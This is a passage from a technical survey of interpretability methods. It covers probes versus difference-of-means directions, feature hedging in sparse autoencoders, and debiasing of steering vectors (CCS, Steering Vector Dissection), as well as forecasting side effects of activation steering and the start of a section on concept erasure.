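where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group averages. This is the Fisher discriminant. As *WAQS* (2026) points out, the inverse covariance gives more weight to directions that vary little within each group. If Σ is the identity matrix, the probe and the difference of means have the same direction.

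*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a range of directions between these two by adding λ times the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it. In the two-variable example, x₁ contains the signal plus noise and x₂ contains only related noise. The table below gives results for several values of λ, expressed as multiples of the average variance τ.

| λ | Weight on x₂ (x₁ has weight 1) | Accuracy | Cosine with the signal's direction |
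|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probe) | −1.01 | 96.9% | 0.70 |
| 0.1τ | −0.90 | 96.7% | 0.74 |
| τ | −0.44 | 93.2% | 0.92 |
| 10τ | −0.07 | 87.9% | 1.00 |
| Very large (difference of means) | 0 | 86.8% | 1 |

x₂ is independent of the concept and correlates only with x₁, so this is an indirect correlation in the strict sense. Giving x₂ more weight in a direction makes the direction better at detecting the concept but also turns it further away from the signal.

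A penalty on large weights, which is common in probe training, has a similar effect to increasing λ. The right setting of λ varies widely between models. In the models studied in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, τ is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so λ = 1 would give almost exactly the difference of means in Llama and almost the pure probe in Gemma.

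Probes have an advantage over the difference of means when a spurious correlation is incomplete. In the formality example, both groups contain formal and informal requests, so formality varies within each group and the probe treats it partly as noise. Suppose d and f have length 1 and are at right angles, and random noise has a variance of 0.01 in each direction. The within-group variance along f is 0.185 from formality plus 0.01 from noise. The probe's weight on formality is only 2.6% of its weight on danger, compared with 50% in the difference of means. With a noise variance of 1, the probe's percentage rises to 42%. If every dangerous request were formal and every harmless one informal, the probe would weight the two properties equally.

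### What the pattern repairs

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared probe weights, which show how best to read a signal from the data, with patterns, which show how the signal appears in the data. In a two-dimensional simulation, the concept shifted points along the horizontal axis. When the researchers added noise along a diagonal, the pattern stayed horizontal, but the probe turned toward the direction perpendicular to the noise. This turn approaches 45° if there is little other noise. The vertical coordinate was uncorrelated with the concept and affected the probe only because it shared noise with the horizontal coordinate.

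Scale also caused an error in the probe's direction. Multiplying the horizontal axis by 1,000 shrank the probe's weight on it in proportion, so small chance weights on the vertical axis could greatly change the direction. Rescaling did not affect the pattern. Putting all activations on the same scale before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

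The researchers then added artificial concepts to photographs, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions. They defined the true direction as the change in activations when the concept was added to an image. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this direction than a standard probe's weights were. The probe was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

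The difference affected how well they could stop networks from relying on the timestamp, which appeared only on melanomas in the training data. They fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the chosen direction. In VGG16, the share of attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best of four kinds of probe. In ResNet18, accuracy on images that all had a timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern and to at most 60% with a probe. However, fine-tuning with the pattern also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

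With two groups, the pattern is the difference between their means. It removes the effect of indirect correlations but keeps every property that is more common among the positive examples. That could explain ResNet18's drop in performance. If the images without timestamps included other diagnoses, the "timestamp" direction would contain some of the evidence for melanoma, and penalizing it would make the network worse at diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for another of their results, in which a probe did better than the pattern.

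Work on steering mostly supports the difference of means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the same vector turns every negative response into its positive counterpart. The difference of means recovers this vector. A classifier may find a similar direction but get the length wrong, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, which may not be the right one. Yet in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, PCA and a related method steered best on two simple tasks, ahead of the difference of means. One of the two steered perfectly but did not separate the classes well.

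### Sparse autoencoders

With an SAE, the analyst can find a direction without a contrast set by looking through the learned dictionary for an entry that responds to the concept. The analyst then steers with that entry's direction. Researchers call the entries latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model uses.

The SAE's designers choose how many latents it has (its width) and how many can be active at once. If either number is too low, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features in one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it with a dictionary of one latent and data containing two features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles.

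Suppose the latent is active exactly when f₁ is present. The direction that minimizes the squared error is the average activation when the latent is on minus the average when it is off:

f₁ + (p − q)·f₂

where p and q are the probabilities of f₂ with and without f₁. This is the formula for a contaminated difference of means. The next table compares it with what the trained SAEs learned.

| Relation between the features | p | q | Formula | Trained latent |
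|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ | f₁ only |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ + 0.2·f₂ | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ + 0.1·f₂ | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ − 0.1·f₂ | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the second row, f₁ is present in 25% of examples. A pure f₁ latent has an average squared error of 0.05, and the mixed one reduces it to 0.04. The mixed latent therefore does better on the measure used for training, even though the pure one is correct.

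Many SAEs also penalize activity. With positive correlation, a high enough penalty prevented mixing, because adding f₂ makes the latent fire slightly more often. The penalty didn't help in the other two correlated cases. Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for both positive and negative correlations.

These correlations are direct because the SAE has to reconstruct both features. It isn't trained on a single target concept that one of the features could be unrelated to.

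To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of the features that the new ones represent, they should lose those parts during the extra training. The researchers measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. They compared this with the movement in SAEs that had the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and never reached zero, even with 65,536.

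In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. The theory predicts this kind of related pair. But nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the experiment can't show how far each latent was from the correct direction.

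Making SAEs wider doesn't fully solve the problem, because wide SAEs are prone to absorption. A latent for American cities might fail to fire on Detroit because a more specific latent fires instead. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by also training small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the input, but these subsets are narrow and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several tests by giving the smaller subsets less weight in training.

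### Too few active latents

A wide dictionary can have the same problem if too few latents are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created data with five features, of which two were present on average. The first feature correlated positively with each of the other four, which were independent of one another. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature. In both cases, none of the four latents picked up any of the other three latents' features.

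A larger simulation had 50 features, with an average of 11 present, but the researchers allowed the SAE only five active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary in this case. Raising the number of active latents to 11 later in training did not fully repair the features, but starting with too many and lowering the number to 11 did.

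The correct number of active latents is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect check. Latents that mix features share components, so their directions overlap more. The check involves training SAEs with different numbers of active latents and computing the average absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions in each. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the correct number. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes using a few latents performed best at roughly the same number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Because the curve can be flat over a wide range, the check is better at ruling out numbers that are much too low than at finding the best one.

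Feature entanglement could cause serious problems for steering. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two topics rarely occur together. Steering with that latent would also subtract the Harry Potter feature from the activations, and the result may not correspond to anything the model has ever represented. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

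### Balancing and matching the examples

When the analyst knows which property is confounding the comparison, the simplest fix is to compare examples that match on that property. In the formality example, suppose there are 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The analyst computes one difference of means from the formal requests (80 dangerous and 30 harmless) and another from the informal requests (20 dangerous and 70 harmless), then averages the two. Formality cancels within each difference, so both equal d plus noise.

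This works better than discarding requests until every cell has 20. If all the examples are equally noisy, the averaged vector is as precise as one from about 73 examples in each group, compared with 40 after discarding. The analyst can also check whether the formal and informal differences point the same way. If they don't, and chance can be ruled out, the model may represent danger differently in formal and informal text, and a single direction may not be adequate.

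Another option is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Ekin and Gandelsman had a language model generate pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaged only over the tokens that expressed age. The resulting direction separated age from gender better. The pairs still need to be balanced even with the right tokens, because a text encoder spreads information across tokens, so the representation of "old" in "an old man" may contain information about gender.

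Both methods need examples of every combination. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each answer label, but their Llama model had no successes on contradictions, which made this impossible for that label. They also suggest removing the part of the vector that lies along the output directions for the label words, or changing the labels in the examples. These options require the analyst to know that the label is the problem.

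### Projecting out variation shared with other classes

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, developed a method that doesn't require naming the unwanted property. Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) uses examples of other concepts to find out which kinds of variation are not specific to the target concept. The steps are:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these averages to get a grand mean.
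2. Subtract the grand mean from the target concept's average. Call the result δ.
3. For each concept, compute a matrix S that gives the mean squared distance of its examples from the grand mean in any direction.
4. Compute A = S(target) − r × the average S of the other concepts, where r sets how strongly to penalize shared variation.
5. Find the k directions with the largest values in A (its leading eigenvectors), and project δ onto them. The result is the steering vector.

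A simplified version of the formality example shows why r matters. Suppose there are many other concepts, 30% of the examples of each are formal, and there is no noise. Then δ is d + 0.5·f, as before. Along f, S is 0.41 for the target and 0.21 for the others. If the analyst keeps only one direction, the ratio of formality to danger falls from 0.5 to 0.48 with r = 1, 0.18 with r = 10 and 0.07 with r = 30.

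To test the method on a known confound, the researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and drew about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics, so that topic correlated spuriously with the concept. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score was 46% lower than with balanced data. For the CCS vector, the cosine was 0.07 and the drop was 12%. Explicitly removing the topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave only a slightly higher score than CCS.

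CCS also beat six other steering methods in every combination of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, which scores concept strength, fluency and relevance together from 0 to 2, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.84 with CCS and 0.48 with the difference of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03, but CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks. These results used values of k and r tuned for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

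The benchmark scores don't measure whether formality or any other particular property changed, so the topic experiment is the best evidence that CCS removes confounds. CCS needs labelled examples of other concepts, and the unwanted property has to vary among them. If it varies only in the target's examples, CCS keeps it as part of the target. Five to ten other concepts provided most of the benefit on AxBench, and performance declined slightly with 50.

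### Splitting a vector into parts

A difference of means averages out variation among the examples that could help separate the properties. In the formality example, if an analyst pairs dangerous and harmless requests at random, the difference is d + f for 56% of pairs, d for 38% and d − f for 6%. The average is still d + 0.5·f, but the analyst can see from the individual differences that d and f can occur separately.

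Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use this kind of variation in a method called Steering Vector Dissection. For each token's activation in the positive examples, they find the most similar activation in a batch of negative examples and subtract it. This pairing may remove some unwanted differences, because formal text will tend to match formal text. They then train a small SAE on the differences, with 16 latents, of which an average of four are active. The SAE has no constant term, so each reconstructed difference is a sum of the latents' directions.

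To interpret each direction, they steer the model with it and ask another language model to describe what changed. They keep directions that are relevant to the positive examples, have the described effect on new prompts and do not duplicate one another. For example, one vector for medical research text split into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

To measure consistency, the researchers had a language model name the main change that steering caused in each of 128 responses, then calculated the average similarity between the names. For medical text, the original vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and the parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. The parts were also more consistent in three of four tests on a vector for unsafe text. In the fourth, the original scored 0.50 and the parts 0.44, because the original mostly represented cyberattacks.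 Some of the improvement came from the filtering, since applying the same filter to individual differences also increased consistency. Subtracting an unwanted part from a composite vector changed the model's behaviour as expected at the earlier layers tested, but had much less effect at the later ones.

The analyst doesn't have to know in advance which properties the vector contains, but has to decide afterwards which parts are unwanted. The method requires many examples (8,192 from each dataset in this study) and a reliable model to interpret the parts. It can't separate properties that always occur together in the differences. Because it uses only 16 latents, it may also be vulnerable to hedging, which the study did not measure.

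### How to choose

A probe is usually the best choice for detecting a concept, because accuracy matters more there than the direction of the probe's weights. A difference of means from balanced examples is a better starting point for steering, or for penalizing a model's use of a concept. If the two directions are very different, correlated noise or differences in scale are likely explanations, and steering with the probe's weights is risky.

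CCS is worth trying when the analyst can't list the properties to balance but has labelled examples of other concepts. Steering Vector Dissection can show what an existing vector contains. If it reveals an unexpected property, the analyst can often go back and balance the examples for that property. An SAE makes most sense when there are no labelled examples, and the analyst should check its width and number of active latents before trusting a latent's direction. With any of these methods, testing the direction on cases the model already handles correctly can expose an answer-label confound that the target cases would hide.

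None of this separates properties that the model itself represents with overlapping directions. As in the Lennon–McCartney example, the analyst can change one without the other by using a longer push in a different direction. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, the push must be 1.25 times as long.

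## Steering one behaviour and predicting what else will move

Steering a language model on one behaviour usually changes many others. The angle between two steering directions poorly predicts which ones, and a forecast based on how the model processes ordinary text is only moderately better. Anyone who steers a model still has to measure the side effects, but a forecast can help them decide which to look for first.

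### The operation and its settings

Ong and colleagues write steering at one layer as

h′ = h + α·n·v

where h is the activation at one token, v is a direction of length 1 for the chosen behaviour, n is the average length of activations at that layer and α is the strength. At α = 0.02, the push is 2% as long as an average activation. A researcher has to choose the strength, the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector.

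When steering is weak, its effects are roughly proportional to the steering strength α, so reducing α shrinks the side effects without making the intervention more selective. Strong steering also damages the model's text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that side effects in two Gemma-2 models generally grew with the intended effect, although weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated measures.

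Usable steering strengths vary widely. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the highest strengths that left the text intact ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) set each vector's strength so that the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose by 0.5. This equalizes total disruption, so a vector that disturbs many things is applied at a lower strength.

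The best layer for steering depends on the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied concepts with one-word answers, such as the next day after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, and recorded how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation (which compares two orderings) of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Billa also divided each effect by how much the same vector changed predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer chosen using the logit lens and 0.09 at the middle layer.

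That advantage may not carry over to broader behaviours. Steering near the output can simply raise the score of the answer word, as the "contradiction" vector did in Yuan and Vlachos's study, but a behaviour such as empathy involves many words. Ong and colleagues steered broad behaviours and got reliable effects just before the middle of all three models they tested.

Side effects can accumulate over a response when a researcher steers at every token, because each token the model generates becomes input for the next. Ong and colleagues steered at every token of the prompt and the response. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered only at the last token of each text and measured the immediate effect, which leaves out any accumulation.

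### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affected others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied 67 behaviours, such as initiative, empathy and the use of analogies, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts that encouraged or suppressed it. Depending on the model, 47 or 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to control. The researchers then steered with each of these vectors and measured all 67 behaviours.

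Each entry in their table estimates how much steering on behaviour i changes behaviour j. They calculated it as follows:

1. Find the widest range of strengths that doesn't make the text degenerate, for example into repetition.
2. At five evenly spaced strengths in that range, generate four responses to each of 96 prompts. The prompts cover six situations, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests, so that each behaviour has an occasion to appear.
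3. Have a separate language model score every response for behaviour j, usually from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the 20 scores, with strength on the horizontal axis.
5. Average the 96 slopes.

In symbols,

Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of [ Σ (α − ᾱ)·s / Σ (α − ᾱ)² ]

where s is the score, ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over a prompt's 20 responses. Multiplying Mᵢⱼ by the width of the range gives the total change in the score. For example, if the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the average score for behaviour j rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 5 and the total change is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points.

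An entry counted as a side effect only if it passed a statistical test corrected for the thousands of entries tested. Steering on one behaviour changed the other in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly when declining a request raised initiative by 1.09 points.

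As a control, the researchers also steered in random directions. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The median side effect of steering a behaviour was about 30 times as large, though the control covered only six cases and one random seed. A stricter control would choose random directions from those in which ordinary activations vary most, since a fully random direction mostly misses them.

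All these figures depend on a language model's scoring. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first, but a human rater's ordering of responses met the researchers' preset standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

One pattern, elaboration versus terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's table. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to increase examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce punchy writing and minimal answers. But 43% to 50% of the individual side effects come mostly from something else, and at least 80% keep their sign when the researchers subtract the pattern. Holding elaboration constant would therefore shrink many of the largest side effects but leave many others in place.

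### Why the angle between directions is a poor guide

Steering a model towards behaviour A can affect behaviour B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects both ways. When they split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these opposite-sign pairs showed the same signs in both halves. A common check for side effects is to compute the cosine between two steering directions, on the assumption that similar directions have similar effects. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot capture this difference.

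Cosine similarity, like any similarity score, is the same for A with B as for B with A. It therefore gives the same prediction for how steering A affects B as for how steering B affects A. When those two effects have opposite signs, at least one of the predictions has the wrong sign.

Even in a simple linear model, steering on A can raise B while steering on B lowers A. Suppose steering on A adds (1, 0) to an activation (x, y), steering on B adds (0, 1), and later layers compute A as x − 0.5y and B as 0.5x + y. Steering on A then raises B by 0.5, and steering on B lowers A by 0.5, even though the two steering directions have a cosine of zero. This happens because the direction that changes a behaviour differs from the direction that detects it, much as a pattern differs from a filter in linear decoding.

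Asymmetry accounts for only part of the failure. A similarity score must get one sign wrong in each pair whose two effects have opposite signs. These errors make up 9% to 13% of the signs among pairs with effects in both directions, so an ideal score could still get about nine in ten right. The scores researchers use do far worse. Ong and colleagues fitted a line relating cosine to measured effect and used it to predict the effects for behaviours left out of the fit. The plain cosine explained 1% of the variance in Gemma-3-12B, 6% in Gemma-3-4B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best variant explained 23%, but no variant was best in all three models, so an analyst would need to know the side effects already to choose the right one.

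### Forecasting from unsteered text

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose represents changing a behaviour and detecting it separately. It has four steps:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from the model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score all 67 behaviours.
2. At the later layer, train a linear probe to predict the score for each behaviour j. Its weights are rⱼ.
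3. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. This is the propagation map.
4. Apply the map to the steering vector, then apply the probe to the result:

predicted effect of i on j = rⱼ · (W·vᵢ)

The sign predicts whether the behaviour will increase or decrease, and the values rank behaviours by their expected change. In the two-dimensional example, where nothing changes between the layers, the formula correctly gives +0.5 and −0.5.

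The researchers tested the method on the 37 to 46 behaviours that their probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors whose measured effects the method did not learn from.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the propagation map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
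| Probe with the propagation map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and its difference from the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking the full list and in coverage. It can be applied to more pairs because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, not a working steering vector.

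The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The tenth of pairs it ranked highest included only 18% to 23% of the pairs with the largest effects, although it predicted the direction correctly for at least 90% of the large effects it identified. The size of a side effect depends mainly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general. Averaging how much each behaviour moved under other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately, but this requires steering first.

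Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing the propagation map with the actual change in activations hardly helped, as the table shows. When the researchers refitted the readout weights to measured side effects and applied them to the actual changes, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text can rely on anything that occurs with the behaviour in that text, and steering may change the behaviour without changing those other things.

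### How far correlation explains the side effects

The strongest pattern in the steering effects accounts for about 64% of their variance, while the strongest pattern in the 67 scores for unsteered responses accounts for only 8.6% to 10%. If side effects simply copied which behaviours go together in ordinary text, one pattern should dominate the unsteered responses too.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. The 64% gives more weight to behaviours that move a lot, while the unsteered figure weights all behaviours equally. Each steering effect is also an average over 1,920 responses, which reduces noise. With equal weights, the steering effects vary along the equivalent of about 5 independent patterns, compared with about 30 for unsteered scores. The two dominant patterns also have little in common, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 between the behaviours' positions in each.

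This is good evidence that the side effects don't mirror how behaviours co-occur in the models' own responses. But correlations in the training text or in the prompts used to compute the vectors could still cause side effects. The results therefore don't show whether any pair of behaviours was correlated directly, indirectly or not at all in the data that shaped the vectors.

| Possible cause | Informative test |
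|---|---|
| Contrast prompts that differ in other ways | Balance the prompts, recompute the vectors and measure again |
| Correlations in the training text | Train otherwise identical models on text with different correlations |
| Superposition | Look for side effects between properties with no statistical link, and vary the width of the layer |
| Consequences of the changed text | Steer while the model processes fixed text, so that its own output cannot feed back |
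| Pushes that are too large | Check whether side effects shrink in proportion at low strengths |
| Fine-tuning | Steer the original and fine-tuned versions of the same model |

The elaboration pattern could come partly from the contrast prompts, because a prompt that encourages thoroughness is also likely to encourage a longer answer. The strength of the pattern a vector produced correlated at 0.93 or higher with how much the vector changed response length. But the pattern's share of the variance did not fall when Ong and colleagues adjusted the judge's scores for length, so a length bias in the scoring can't fully explain it. Steering too strongly is also unlikely to be the main cause, since most scores changed almost linearly with steering strength within the ranges tested.

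Two studies examined co-activation, meaning how often sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are active together. Duan steered on 300 features in each of several models and counted how many features changed at a later layer. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, predictions from co-activation alone had rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.20 with this count. The correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.61 when the predictions used a broader set of statistics, including how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature's own and how strongly that direction affects the output words. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that co-activation added no reliable information about how strong a push a feature needs, though they estimated it from only 99 prompts.

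These results are weak evidence against correlation as a cause. Both studies measured how much a feature co-activates with others overall, but neither tested whether steering it affects those particular features. Correlations in the training text can also crowd feature directions together, as in the bag-of-words experiment, so a geometric predictor may succeed because of those correlations.

Fine-tuning may also entangle behaviours. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The paper proposes that fine-tuning makes activations vary less evenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. If so, behaviours could become entangled without being correlated in the training text.

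### Choosing a vector by its effects

The text that activates a feature can be a misleading guide to the effect of steering with it. Chalnev and colleagues found an SAE feature that responds to months following a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made Gemma-2-2B write the digits of years. Here the property correlates directly with what the model is trained to predict, because a year often comes next.

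Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, chooses a vector by its measured effects on generated text:

1. Steer the model with 50,000 vectors taken from a larger SAE, each at the strength that raises the loss by 0.5.
2. Pass the generated text back through the model and record how much the average activation of each of 16,384 SAE features differs from its average in unsteered text.
3. Fit a linear map from the vector x to these changes, ŷ = x·M + b.
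4. To target feature j, take column j of M, scale it to length 1 and subtract M·b, also scaled to length 1.

According to the map, column j is the direction that most increases the target feature. The subtracted term counteracts changes that tend to occur regardless of which vector is used.

The researchers steered towards nine topics and rated the output by multiplying a topic score by a coherence score, each between 0 and 1. With each method at its best strength, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for a difference of means and 0.13 for the SAE feature's own direction. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.34, but the difference of means did better on four of the nine topics.

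The formula doesn't explicitly hold the other features constant. When the researchers solved for a vector that would do so, the average score fell to 0.12. They suggest that the way they set strengths already penalizes side effects. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 limit at a lower strength, so its measured effect on the target is smaller. The scores cover only topic and coherence, so they don't show whether any particular side effect shrank.

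Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define a cost for changes along other features and minimize it. For a change δ in the activations, the cost is

δᵀ·Σ·δ

where Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over ordinary text. This makes changes expensive in directions that the model's activations often occupy. In tests on a Qwen model, a higher cost went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

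However, a change with a low penalty can still move unrelated properties. If we ignore the method's requirement that activations keep their length, the change with the lowest penalty for a fixed effect along a direction d is proportional to Σ⁻¹·d, the same form as a probe's weights. In the two-variable example from the start, moving x₁ by 1 along the signal's own direction, (1, 0), has a penalty of 1.8. Moving it by 1 along the probe's direction, (1, −1.01), has the lowest possible penalty, 1.29, but also moves the unrelated x₂.

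Another option is choosing among existing features. Duan ranked features by their predicted side effects, then steered with those ranked best and worst. Relative to their effect on the output, the best-ranked features changed 26% fewer later features in Llama-3.1-8B, 13% fewer in GPT-2 small and 4% fewer in Gemma-2-2B. Pythia-70M showed no clear difference. The most informative statistic varied between models, so the ranking has to be fitted to each one. For a side effect known in advance, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts the vector to reduce its measured harm to safety while keeping most of the intended effect.

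### Signs that steering will be unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

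Two measurements on the contrast set predicted which behaviours would be unreliable. One, directional agreement, is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. If the differences all have the same length and their average cosine is 0.3, the steering vector is only 0.3 times as long as each difference, because most of their content cancels when averaged.

Separability is the gap between the average activations of positive and negative examples along the steering direction, divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If the activations are normally distributed, a separability of 4 leaves 2% of positive examples on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a separability of 1 leaves 31%.

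Adding instructions or worked examples to the contrast prompts made the differences agree more closely, but none of the seven prompt formats steered systematically better than the others. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one format than for choosing a format. Different formats produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities between them as low as 0.07, but these vectors still worked about equally well on average. An analyst may therefore have several usable vectors and can pick the one with the fewest side effects.

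A vector that works at low strength may still have side effects. Khan and colleagues measured the smallest push along an SAE feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. A push also moves overlapping features, so several of them may contribute to the effect. The study did not measure side effects, but Duan found that this kind of crowding was the best single predictor of them in GPT-2 small.

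### A check before use

1. Balance the contrast set, then calculate directional agreement and separability. If both are low, a single direction may not be adequate.

2. Choose the layer and strength on prompts kept separate from the final test. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, keeps the strongest effect with a coherence score of at least 75, and then searches nearby in steps of 0.1.

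3. Compare the vector with random ones at the same strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ten random vectors and flags settings at which steering has degraded the model's answers.

4. Forecast the side effects with probes and a propagation map. Use the forecast to decide what to examine first, but don't drop behaviours from the list because it predicts no change. Include initiative, examples and brevity, which steering often affects, and any behaviour where a change would be costly.

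5. Steer at several strengths on new prompts that give each listed behaviour a chance to appear. Record the change in every behaviour and the share of responses that moved the wrong way. If generating full responses is expensive, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) offers a classifier that predicts the outcome from the first few tokens. It scored about 0.8 out of 1 on new combinations of prompts and familiar concepts.

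6. Run the same tests with a written instruction in place of the vector. In the Gemma-2 models that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* evaluated, no steering method beat prompting on the overall trade-off between the intended effect and side effects.

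## Erasing a concept or editing a fact without damaging its correlates

Concept erasure removes information about a concept from a model's activations, so that neither later layers nor anyone who receives the activations can detect the concept. A company might want to erase gender from the representations it uses to screen job applications. If gender correlates with profession in the data, removing every trace of gender also removes some information about profession. Developers face similar trade-offs when they stop an image generator from drawing something or change a single fact in a language model.

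### Erasing a direction

Most erasure methods are linear projections, which flatten the activations along one or more directions. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced one of the best known, iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Call its weights w.
2. Remove the component of every activation x along w:

x′ = x − w·(w·x)/|w|²

3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no classifier does better than chance.

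One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each predict the concept to some extent.

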